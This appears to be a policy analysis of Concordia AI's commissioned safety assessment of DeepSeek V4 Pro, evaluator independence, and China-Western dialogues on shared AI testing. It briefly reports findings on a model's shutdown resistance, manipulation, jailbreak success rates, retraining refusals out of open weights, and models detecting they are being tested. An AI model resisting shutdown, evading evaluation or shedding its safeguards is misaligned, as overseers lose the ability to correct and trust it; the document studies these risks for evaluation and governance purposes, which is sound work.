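Concordia says it designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms address different threats to independence, some more effectively than others.

The basic threat to the assessment's independence is that DeepSeek paid for it. An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it, much as a company's financial auditor does. Fixing the fee in advance removes the simplest version of this problem, since Concordia could not earn more by reporting good results. It would help to know how large the fee was compared with Concordia's other income, because a payment that covered a tenth of a research team's salaries would create much less pressure than one that covered most of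 them.

A fixed fee also doesn't remove Concordia's incentive to win the next contract. Under DeepSeek's December policy, the model card published with each release will summarize evaluation results, including those from outside evaluators, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). DeepSeek may therefore need outside evaluations regularly, and Concordia would be an obvious choice. Other Chinese developers considering hiring Concordia will also have noticed how it treated its first well-known client.

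A reputation for leniency would also lose Concordia business, because its reports are useful to a developer only if readers believe them. But a developer can easily tell when a report has hurt it, whereas readers may take years to discover that an evaluator has been too lenient. A contract covering several future models, signed before the first results, would reduce the pressure to be lenient, as would a common fund that paid evaluators without letting each developer choose its own evaluator.

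Concordia controlled the design, so DeepSeek could not steer it toward tests the model would pass. But DeepSeek could still anticipate the tests, because Concordia had been publishing results from named benchmarks for about a year, and a developer could prepare for those benchmarks without special access. Contamination checks offer some protection against memorized answers, but they may not detect broader training on similar questions.

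The most valuable term is probably DeepSeek's agreement not to review, change or block the findings, which *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports from the South China Morning Post's account. DeepSeek therefore could not commission the assessment and publish only the favorable findings. The results include several unfavorable ones, such as the shutdown rate and the model's poor showing on harmful persuasion. These do not prove that Concordia was under no pressure, but they are better evidence of independence than the contract terms alone.

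Giving up any review also has a drawback, because a developer may know that an evaluator used the wrong setting or misunderstood how a feature works. DeepSeek could submit factual corrections, and Concordia could publish them with its replies. This would catch such errors without giving the developer control over the conclusions.

DeepSeek chose the evaluator and the model, and it could have chosen not to commission an assessment at all. If developers commission public assessments only for models they expect to do fairly well, every report could be accurate while the published reports as a group make the industry look safer than it is. The terms of a contract for one model cannot prevent this, but a commitment to have every flagship model assessed and to publish the results each time would.

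The account of the terms also comes from Concordia. DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment. There is no particular reason to doubt Concordia's account, but publishing the relevant parts of the contract would let outsiders check it.

Concordia also has a less obvious conflict of interest. DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework that Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Concordia has an interest in showing that the framework works. This may make Concordia stricter or more lenient, depending on whether it cares more about the framework's reputation or its adoption.

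### Black-box access and timing

Concordia relied on black-box testing through an API. But the weights of V4 Pro 0813 had been public since August, so Concordia could have downloaded them and trained the refusals away without asking DeepSeek.

Concordia's guidance for open-weight models, also published in November, recommends this kind of test. The assessment's unguarded results show what happens when someone uses the model without external filters. They do not cover a retrained version, so they are best read as a lower bound on the risk from the open weights. Cost may have been a reason for this omission, since retraining a very large model takes a lot of computing power, but well-funded attackers could afford it.

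The timing limited the assessment's influence more than the access did. It appeared in November, 104 days after DeepSeek released the weights, which is about two and a half times the median delay among the late safety results that SemiAnalysis counted. People could already download the model by then, so no finding could have reversed the release.

Businesses could still use the results to decide whether to add their own guardrails, and DeepSeek could use them to improve its next model. An assessment before release could do more, because the developer could still delay releasing the weights or keep the model on its own servers. Stan reported that Tencent had the safety companies Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release that same month. In early testing, however, the developer controls all access to the model, and a launch date pressures the evaluator to finish quickly.

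### Comparison with Western evaluations

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the April version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek was not its client, so CAISI had no fee or future contract at stake. CAISI also committed to an overall set of benchmarks in advance. Concordia describes no such commitment in its summary. Adding one would be easy and would reassure readers that an evaluator had not dropped a test because the client's model did badly.

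CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but it has its own stake in the results because it belongs to a government that regards Chinese AI companies as rivals. Its commitment to a fixed set of benchmarks is also useful here, because such a commitment limits any evaluator's ability to favor either side, regardless of who funds the evaluation.

Concordia had more freedom to publish than some American developers give outside evaluators. Under the stricter arrangements in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, the developer had the final say over what was published. But evaluators who worked with American companies before release had the advantage of being able to affect the launch.

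No Western evaluator seems to have published a comparable safety assessment of the August version by early December 2026. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the American research group FAR.AI, examined the April version and found that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. This agrees with Concordia's finding that the model's safety training is brittle under attack. The two results cannot be compared to tell whether the August version improved, because FAR.AI measured how often attacks succeeded, while Concordia measured the change in a safety score.

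Western tests of the August version's general abilities are easier to find. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, by the American testing company Vals AI, ranks it 27th of 36 models on the company's overall index, with a score of about 53%. DeepSeek's model card, reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, describes it as "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available". CAISI had earlier found that the April version did worse on some benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's technical report than on those the company chose to include. The test results fit Concordia's judgment that the model was behind the frontier, although general ability is only a rough guide to dangerous capability.

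Cyber offense may be an exception. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, an article on the news site it-daily, reported that the model had mixed results on general benchmarks but was impressive at detecting security vulnerabilities. This agrees with Concordia's assessment of the same version, which named help with finding and exploiting software flaws as a main concern. The findings on shutdown resistance, manipulation and adaptive jailbreaks still rest on Concordia's tests alone. Because the weights are public, a Western laboratory could repeat those tests on the same model without DeepSeek's permission if Concordia shared its prompts and scoring rules.

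## Dialogues and workshops on shared testing methods

Evaluators can repeat one another's tests only if they share prompts, tools and scoring rules. Researchers from China and the West have met regularly since 2023 to discuss AI safety. They have discussed testing at meetings in Singapore, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They have agreed on a good deal about what to test but have done very little testing together.

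### The Singapore workshop

On December 3, 2024, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop in Singapore on AI safety testing. The foundation is a nonprofit that Singapore's government set up to promote open-source testing tools. More than 20 researchers and policy specialists from over six countries met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without revealing who said it. Concordia AI's published summary therefore names nobody, and some participants may not endorse all of it.

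The participants concluded that formal testing standards "may be premature" because evaluators were still learning which methods worked. They preferred to let different approaches develop. In the meantime, evaluators could share how well benchmarks, manual red-teaming and red-teaming by AI agents had worked for particular risks.

They saw more promise in jointly developing open suites of tests that anyone could run. Some also proposed shared testing environments and coordinated red-team exercises, which could give early warning of dangerous capabilities. Another idea was a common research agenda, with prizes for solving specific testing problems.

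The participants did not agree on how to handle knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses. Restricting what a model knows about biology could hold back useful research, and one possible compromise was to limit access to vetted users. The disagreement affects scoring as well as policy, since one evaluator might count a correct answer to a virology question as useful and another as a safety failure.

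A single classification of risks was also unattainable, although the participants considered views of AI risk around the world "fundamentally compatible". Without one, two laboratories can both report on loss of control while testing different behaviors. For example, Concordia's platform measures honesty under that heading, while its DeepSeek assessment also measured resistance to shutdown.

Waiting to write standards was reasonable, because a standard written in late 2024 might well have relied on benchmarks that the best models nearly saturated within a year. But the group did not have to delay the open assessment suites, and it does not appear to have produced one in the two years since.

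### Singapore as host

Later work in Singapore made more progress on the research agenda. The government hosted an International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and another in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presented the results of the second exchange, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Oskar Galeev of Concordia was the third lead writer, and Brian Tse sat on the steering committee. Concordia also helped run the secretariat with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is responsible for the country's digital industries.

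The contributors included staff from CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit their employers. Nobody from CAISI or DeepSeek is on the list.

The group's testing priorities include harder tests of cyber capabilities and studies of how much a model increases what an attacker can do. The group and Concordia's guidance both recommend testing open-weight models before release by deliberately retraining them for harm. The group also wants evaluations that remain valid when a model detects that it is being tested. Funders in different countries can work from this list, but a laboratory would still have to build the tests.

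Singapore is a useful host partly because it can work with Chinese institutions that American officials would find difficult to approach. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that Singapore had collaborated on red-teaming with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). BAAI is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named organizations.

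Singapore also has its own reasons to host, because its officials and the other contributors regard uncertainty about safety as an obstacle to adopting AI, and the country mostly uses models developed elsewhere. Concordia held another event on frontier risks there in January 2026 with IMDA's support, according to SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* (2026). Singapore can bring evaluators together, but American and Chinese developers still decide who may test their unreleased models.

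### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists and policy experts, who usually sign a joint statement at the end of each meeting. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in Oxford in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025, and London in 2026. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organized the London meeting with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

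At the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, participants called for safety assurances from developers, research on AI that is safe by design, and global red lines for AI behavior that outsiders could verify. The signatories included Bengio, Yao, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, according to Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed.

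Verifiable red lines are the hardest of these requests for evaluators to meet. If countries agreed that no AI system may copy itself without permission, evaluators would have to agree on what tools to give a model, how many attempts to allow, and whether a copy that fails to run counts. Until they did, each side could sincerely claim that its own models complied.

The April 2026 statement from London was more specific about testing. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University, published the full text in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants asked leading AI jurisdictions, particularly the United States and China, to build domestic capacity to evaluate models for cyberattack capability and biological uplift, meaning how much a model helps experts and non-experts misuse biology.

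They also wanted governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. A legal compact would make these thresholds more than voluntary. For biology, they proposed tiers of oversight modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, and early access for authorities to the riskiest systems.

Separate national testing has practical advantages, since neither country would have to show a rival its hazardous test material or unreleased models. But two national institutes could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the participants did not propose a way to reconcile them. They called it essential to share information about cyber threats, such as signs of attacks, across borders, but did not say the same about test methods or results.

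The English and Chinese versions also differ slightly. In the English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in the official Chinese translation they should commit to working together on prevention. The word "domestic", which describes evaluation capacity in the English, is translated as *zizhu*, which is closer to "independent" or "self-directed". A Chinese reader might therefore expect more cooperation between governments on prevention, and more independence in testing, than an English reader would.

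In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that China and the United States had launched an official dialogue on AI, but the timing alone doesn't show that the London meeting contributed to it. No legal agreement on capability thresholds had followed by early December.

The link to the Singapore exchange is clearer. All four founders of the dialogues sat on the exchange's steering committee, and its contributors recommended some of the same measures, including uplift studies and filtering dangerous biology out of training data. This overlap helps ideas carry over from one meeting to the next, but it also makes repeated agreement weaker evidence of a broad consensus, because some of the same people are agreeing each time.

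### The forums in Shanghai

The World AI Conference has much more political weight than the other meetings. China's premier opened it in 2025, and Xi Jinping gave the opening speech in 2026. An action plan released at the 2025 conference proposed that countries share platforms for safety tests and recognize each other's results, but it did not name an organization to build the platforms.

The same conference produced updated safety commitments for Chinese companies. Five more companies joined the original 17 signatories, and all of them promised to test their models and exchange experience internationally. Concordia AI noted that the commitments did not define frontier risks and that the companies' published examples of good practice were fairly generic. Evaluators would have learned little from those examples about how to run a test.

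Concordia held its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum at the conference on July 19, 2026. More than 20 experts and policymakers discussed monitoring frontier risks, responding to AI agents that get out of control, and managing risks globally, according to People's Daily Online's *AIセキュリティガバナンスの成果が上海で発表* (2026). The speakers included Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations' technology envoy.

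Concordia and its partners released five pieces of work at the forum. According to Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026), one was version 2.0 of the monitoring platform, which covers more than 80 models from 16 companies and includes harmful manipulation as a fifth risk. Others included a draft report on responding to AI emergencies, which was open for comment, and a database of more than 200 safety benchmarks.

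The database is probably the most useful of these for shared testing because it gives laboratories a common place to look for tests they could both use, though they would still have to agree on the test settings. Concordia and its partners prepared this work beforehand, so it is better evidence of Concordia's abilities than of potential agreement between Chinese and foreign experts.

Many speakers thought that testing an AI agent once before release was not enough, because its behavior depends on the tools, data and permissions it has once deployed. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, emphasized permission controls, activity logs and real-time monitoring. This approach is sensible for safety but makes test results harder to compare. The same model would need different tests if it could only read a hotel's bookings than if it had access to the hotel's payment system.

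Wei is also a vice-chair of the working group that Zhou leads at TC260, so foreign speakers at the forum could talk to two of the people who will shape China's national testing standards. Any influence from such conversations would be hard to trace, but it could eventually matter more than the documents released at the forum.

Shanghai AI Laboratory held a separate forum at the conference two days earlier. In *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*, Long and Wang (2026) reported a debate there about open-weight models. Sören Mindermann, who also helped lead the writing in Singapore, suggested filtering the most dangerous pandemic-related knowledge out of training data and checking the identity of people who use high-risk capabilities. Long and Wang mention no plan to test either idea jointly.

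### A network instead of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founding members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another research body under the industry ministry.

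Singer and colleagues found that in mid-2025 the association did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, while members such as CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory did the testing. This arrangement meant the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. Canada, France and India had also chosen a network structure.

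It is hard for a foreign institute to find a single partner for a joint test that can obtain the model, approve the exchange of sensitive test material, run the test and vouch for the result. Shanghai AI Laboratory is the strongest technical candidate, but Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found little public evidence that it could demand early access to other companies' models. The laboratory also trains its own models, so other developers might not want to show a competitor their unreleased ones.

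An agreement with the association might not bind its members, and an agreement with one member would cover only that member's work. BAAI is on the Entity List, which could also complicate American dealings with the network. In July 2025, a senior official at China's main economic planning agency publicly confirmed that the association had government support. This support makes the association a more credible representative but does not give it power over developers or regulators.

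Graylin and colleagues also make a good case for the network. Its members are becoming more specialized. Shanghai is building much of the testing technology, while researchers in Beijing work on which risks to test and how to govern them. A foreign institute could therefore choose the best partner for each task. This approach could work well for comparing benchmarks, which requires little authority, but much less well for testing models before release.

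The association has started to include foreign officials and experts in these discussions. More than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, attended its closed evening session on evaluation and standards on July 18, 2026. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* that Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation and argued that reproducible evaluations build trust. Participants discussed mutual recognition of standards, but the institute reported no agreement or joint test.

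### What mutual recognition would require

In March 2026, Zhou suggested, but did not formally propose, that countries explore recognizing one another's evaluation results. The idea also has support outside TC260. Graylin and colleagues heard Chinese and foreign attendees in Shanghai argue for mutual recognition, shared test suites and an international evaluation standard similar to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

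Governments would first have to decide whether to recognize each other's measurements or each other's verdicts on whether a model is safe. Britain could accept a Chinese laboratory's figure for how often a model completes a simulated cyberattack and still apply its own threshold for release. Accepting a Chinese verdict would be much harder, because the two countries would need similar thresholds and a similar idea of what "safe" (*anquan*) includes. Western governments would be unlikely to accept a certificate that depended partly on political content.

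To recognize each other's measurements, the laboratories would still have to agree on the exact version of the model and every test setting. They could then test the same model and compare results. An open-weight model would be easiest to start with, because both could download identical copies. Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses the British institute's Inspect AI software for some of its tests.

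The laboratories would also need to know how much their scores might differ by chance. Suppose each draws 200 questions at random from a large shared pool, and the model can answer 60% of the pool correctly. In 95% of such comparisons, the two scores would be within about 10 percentage points of each other, or about 3 points if each laboratory drew 2,000 questions. Chance could easily explain a five-point gap with 200 questions, but with 2,000 the same gap would suggest a real difference in method.

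Some differences would come from the testers' skill. If one laboratory measures a success rate of 30% on hacking tasks and the other gets 60% with better tools, the average of 45% would understate what the model can do. For dangerous capabilities, the higher score should count once the other laboratory has reproduced it.

Secrecy is probably the hardest problem. The most informative tests may contain hazardous biological details or unpublished software flaws, and a developer that obtained the questions could train its model on them. Each laboratory could keep its questions private and share its methods, its results and a harmless sample of the questions, but the other side would then need a way to audit the work. The Singapore agenda lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a research topic of its own.

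This kind of audit may be politically sensitive. The vice-chairs of Zhou's working group come from bodies that include a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI. Western institutes would want to know who could see any cyber test they shared, and Chinese institutes would have similar concerns about Western security agencies.

Cooperation does not necessarily require trust or identical rules. At a session that Graylin and colleagues attended in Shanghai, participants argued that countries could start with shared vocabularies and protocols for reporting incidents. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union, though adversaries, made to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies.

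Cyberattacks by criminals or terrorists may be the most promising subject for a first shared test. Graylin and colleagues expect Chinese officials to be more open to cooperating against such threats than to proposals about loss of control. Tse told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news outlet, that discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure had increased in China. But cyber tests can reveal offensive techniques, so a first exercise might have to use software flaws that vendors have already fixed.

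### Statements and shared tests

Years of dialogue have produced statements, but none of these meetings appears to have led to a protocol that Chinese and Western evaluators ran together, a jointly built test set for severe risks, or a result that one side published and the other reproduced.

Singapore's red-teaming exercise with BAAI is the closest example of shared testing, but it involved only Singapore and one Chinese institution. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, co-authored by a Concordia researcher, is a shared reference work rather than a shared test. It documents the safety features of AI agents already in use.

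The methods that evaluators in both countries already use have spread mostly through open publication. Western researchers published their benchmarks and software, and Chinese evaluators adopted them without needing an agreement. This has probably done more than the dialogues to make scores comparable.

Publication works less well for tests that are too dangerous to release or that require access to an unreleased model. Such tests need agreements between institutions, which personal contacts from earlier meetings could make easier to reach. Outsiders may also miss some of the benefits of closed meetings, since participants can change their own methods without saying where the idea came from.

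Graylin and colleagues also describe the objection that Beijing gives up little by cooperating and could gain legitimacy for its controls on political content. They accept that the skeptics may be right about China's motives, but still think an arrangement is worthwhile if it improves on the status quo and gives each side something new to verify. A shared test limited to cyberattacks could meet that standard without endorsing content controls, while another statement of principles would give neither side anything new to verify.

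## Influence on companies, regulators and international reports

A bridging organization can affect what particular companies and governments do even without a shared test. From weakest to strongest, the evidence of its influence is that people listen to it, cite its work, hire or appoint it, or change what they do because of it. Only the last can make a model safer, but it is also the hardest to prove, because companies and officials seldom explain their decisions and usually have several reasons for them.

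Most documented signs of influence concern Concordia AI. Many show that people listened to it or gave it a role, but very few suggest that anyone acted differently as a result.

### The 2026 visit to the United States

Concordia's visit to the United States in autumn 2026 shows that American companies are willing to listen. Its delegation briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco on China's approach to AI safety and met technology companies in New York and Washington. It also appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and at events around the United Nations General Assembly. Politico reported the visit on November 18, and Maxwell summarized that report for SFist, a San Francisco news site, the same day.

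Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said the discussions covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns, and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Concordia's research gives it a good basis for answering the second question, but it could offer only an informed guess about the Chinese government's position on a mutual slowdown.

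Neither question is about how to test a model. The Americans seem to have valued Concordia mainly as a guide to Chinese opinion, although this account of their interests comes from Concordia's own staff.

Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia. This may suggest a longer relationship than a single briefing, but Maxwell does not say what the discussions covered or report any result. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment. The reported meetings in Washington were with companies, so they are not evidence that Concordia reached American officials. At the time, the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Such a rule would apply based on a model's origin, regardless of its safety test results.

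### The European AI Office's workshop

Concordia AI says it was one of the 20 organizations that the European AI Office selected to take part in a July 2026 workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. The office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) appeared on June 12 and gave applicants nine days to respond. Applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations "and/or" a record of thought leadership on the subject, so the office could choose an organization for its writing alone. Concordia mentions both criteria in its account but does not say that either was enough, which may make the selection sound more demanding than it was.

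At the online workshop on July 15, the office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators. Participants suggested clarifications and commented on how to score financial and managerial independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. They may have helped shape the standard European regulators use to judge outside evaluations, which could matter more than a briefing at OpenAI. But the event page does not link any suggestion to a particular organization, and the office may still change its views.

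The European Commission does not name the 20 organizations on that page either, so the evidence for Concordia's selection is Concordia's own statement. The statement is probably true, since the office could easily contradict it. Concordia claims only that the office selected it, and one of the 20 organizations did not attend the workshop, so Concordia may not have attended. Selection also did not make Concordia an approved evaluator, and the workshop did not cover the requirements for experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate models.

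The office in Brussels may also have influenced Concordia in Beijing. The office wants evaluators to be free of a developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Four months after the workshop, Concordia published its DeepSeek assessment with a statement about its fee and its control of the tests, which addresses much the same concerns. Concordia may have learned from the European proposal, or it may have followed ordinary auditing practice.

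### Writing international reports

Ng belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. This counts as an appointment, but its effect is hard to trace. The report lists the group's 24 members after the lead writers, chapter leads and core writers, and gives only their names and affiliations. Another member, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, also studies Chinese AI policy, so an outsider cannot safely credit even a passage about China to Ng.

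Concordia had a larger part in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Ng and Oskar Galeev were among the seven people who coordinated the writing, and Ng and another colleague, Jonathan Lee, were among the seven members of the secretariat. People in these positions can affect which subjects a report emphasizes. For example, Casper and Mindermann name the safety of open-weight models as one of three research priorities that had become critical over the previous year, and Concordia was working on that subject.

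That priority would probably have made the list without any prompting from Concordia, because the report estimates that open-weight models were only three to 12 months behind the best closed ones and links powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the paper led by Oxford researchers, cites the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia as one of three examples of independent proposals for managing frontier risks. This is weak evidence of outside recognition, because Tse is the ninth of the paper's 29 authors. The citation is also not a recommendation, because the paper sets out problems without proposing solutions. According to a note on the first page, its authors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

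Some of the same people worked on several of these documents. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, co-wrote the Oxford paper and was in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*. He also gave feedback on the open-weight framework by Concordia and the developer Z.ai. Tse and colleagues there cite the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, both of which Concordia's staff had helped write, as major reports of scientific consensus that stress the urgency of managing open-weight risks.

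Treating each document as separate evidence of Concordia's influence counts some of the same people several times. This overlap is not improper in a small field.

### Adoption in Chinese policy

Concordia holds positions close to Chinese policymaking, including membership of the AI safety working group at TC260, the national standards committee. These positions show that officials are willing to include Concordia in discussions. Showing that it changed a standard would require finding a provision that appeared after Concordia proposed it and that nobody else was already promoting.

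Some citations may show regulators influencing these organizations, rather than the reverse. Tse and colleagues, for example, cite TC260's advice that open-source developers and communities should work together on risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security obligations. This shows that Concordia built on official guidance, but it isn't evidence that TC260 used Concordia's work.

Influence is more likely to appear in the safety commitments that Chinese companies updated in July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia released their framework at the same conference, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as a model for developers to adopt. The companies promised to strengthen their assessment of risks from the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". The paper calls this only a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

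The framework is much more specific than the companies' commitments. One of its red lines for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents, and it lists benchmarks for testing this, such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. If the companies had adopted the framework, their commitments would probably contain something similar. Instead, the wording is vague and could have come from many sources. The framework's publication can't have prompted the commitments, because both documents appeared at the same event, although drafts may have circulated earlier.

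Official interest in severe risks also began well before the framework. The Carnegie Endowment traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023, senior Chinese figures took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Carnegie found that this helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority, though economic growth still ranked higher. TC260 warned about deception, self-replication and biological weapons in February 2024, 17 months before the framework.

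CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026, seven months after Concordia's framework appeared. The timing is consistent with Concordia having influenced the benchmark, but CAICT's president had already publicly stressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Concordia could still have helped turn these general concerns into specific tests. Similar thresholds or a shared, unusual choice of test would be stronger evidence of this than the dates.

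Even a clear borrowing from the framework would not show how much credit Concordia deserved. If a national standard adopted yellow lines, for example, the idea would seem more likely to have come through Shanghai AI Laboratory, given Zhou Bowen's role at TC260, even if Concordia's staff had drafted the passage.

Similar ideas can also spread through other channels, such as the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. Its report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance, and coordinating evaluations so that their results are comparable. The report also assesses 24 countries and finds most of them better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification.

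Concordia has promoted much the same agenda, but it is not among the report's listed contributors, who include people from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Western bodies such as the British Standards Institution. Its absence may only reflect who belonged to the program or was invited. Concordia's ideas could also have reached the writers indirectly, perhaps through Henry Papadatos of the French nonprofit SaferAI, who contributed to this report and co-wrote the Oxford paper with Tse. But the report makes it hard to argue that Chinese experts would have ignored comparable testing without Concordia.

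### Developers after poor results

The first report from Concordia's monitoring platform showed that misuse risk had fallen in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax model families. Those declines happened before the report came out, so it cannot have caused them, and they are not evidence that publishing poor results pushes developers to improve their models.

The timing also rules out the commissioned assessment as a cause of DeepSeek's progress between April and August 2026. Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro much safer than its predecessor, but did not publish this finding until November. Concordia's earlier platform results and DeepSeek's own testing might each have contributed.

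The improvement in misuse safeguards that Concordia reported in May 2026 is a better candidate. It followed the first report's poor results on harmful biology and chemistry requests. Researchers could investigate by comparing models' scores on the platform's benchmarks with their scores on similar benchmarks that Concordia did not use. If the models had improved only on the platform's benchmarks, developers were probably responding to them. That would be real influence, but the models might have learned to pass particular tests without becoming much safer.

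Z.ai's relationship with Concordia is closer. The November 2026 framework for open-weight models lists three Z.ai employees as contributors, alongside five from Concordia. The framework recommends staged releases for some models, and Z.ai had already staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August. The company may have acted on Concordia's advice before it was published, since Concordia and the American research group FAR.AI had held a workshop on governing open-weight models in Shanghai that summer. Z.ai's experience could just as plausibly have shaped the advice.

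### Did Concordia change DeepSeek's release policy?

DeepSeek's December policy on systemic risk is the strongest candidate for a change in behavior. It appeared about a week after Concordia's assessment, but other events make it less clear that the assessment led to the policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | A newspaper reports that DeepSeek has quietly completed a frontier risk evaluation |
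| July 2026 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia release version 2.0 of their framework |
| July 2026 | The Future of Life Institute gives DeepSeek an F for safety |
| October 2026 | SemiAnalysis finds published safety results for only 3.6% of Chinese model releases |
| Late November 2026 | Concordia publishes the assessment that DeepSeek commissioned |
| December 3, 2026 | DeepSeek publishes its policy |

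A week is very little time to write and approve such a policy. DeepSeek could have seen the results earlier, but Concordia says the company had no role in interpreting or approving them. This arrangement makes the assessment more credible, but also makes it less likely that its findings shaped the policy. Both the assessment and the policy probably followed from an earlier decision by DeepSeek to deal with severe risks more openly.

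The wording of DeepSeek's policy is stronger evidence of a link to the framework, because it refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0. Tse and colleagues describe these categories as covering cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control, and large-scale harmful manipulation. Criticism from the Future of Life Institute or SemiAnalysis might have pushed DeepSeek to publish a policy, but would not explain its choice of categories. However, Concordia shares credit for the framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a Chinese company might cite a state-backed laboratory's framework with or without Concordia's involvement.

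DeepSeek may have been preparing for European regulators as well as responding to Chinese ones. Concordia's assessment uses the term "systemic risk" in a sense closer to European law than to the 2025 framework, and DeepSeek's policy appears to do the same. The European rules also give outside evaluators an important role, and DeepSeek now plans to include outside evaluators' results in its model cards.

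DeepSeek's policy only partly follows Concordia's advice. The company's plan to test models without guardrails before releasing their weights fits that advice. But its standard release procedure for less capable models fits poorly with the lower capability thresholds that Tse and colleagues recommend for open weights. It also fits poorly with the assessment's warning that less capable models can still be risky to deploy.

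The framework very probably supplied some of the policy's categories, but the assessment probably did not cause DeepSeek to write the policy. A citation in a company's release policy is still more useful than one in a research paper because it can affect a release decision. The first clear sign of this would be if DeepSeek delayed a model or kept its weights private because of a test result in one of those categories.

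## Whether these organizations are seen as neutral

DeepSeek's release policy refers to a framework that Concordia AI co-wrote. An American regulator might not accept that framework, or a test result from Concordia, however good the work was. The regulator would probably object that a Beijing group can't be neutral, but people mean several things by "neutral".

### Four meanings of "neutral"

An evaluator is independent of developers if no company can steer or suppress its findings. CAISI was independent of DeepSeek when it tested the April version of V4 Pro. But CAISI is part of the US government, so it isn't independent of governments.

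Some organizations are useful because they are close to a government. The Carnegie Endowment found it credible that the China AI Safety and Development Association had Beijing's support, though the exact relationship was unclear. Foreign institutes want to talk to the association largely because of that support.

An even-handed method means using the same tests, settings and publication rules for every model, whichever country it comes from. An evaluator can do this even while one of the developers is paying it, and can fail to do so when no money is involved, for example by publishing only the results that suit its own country.

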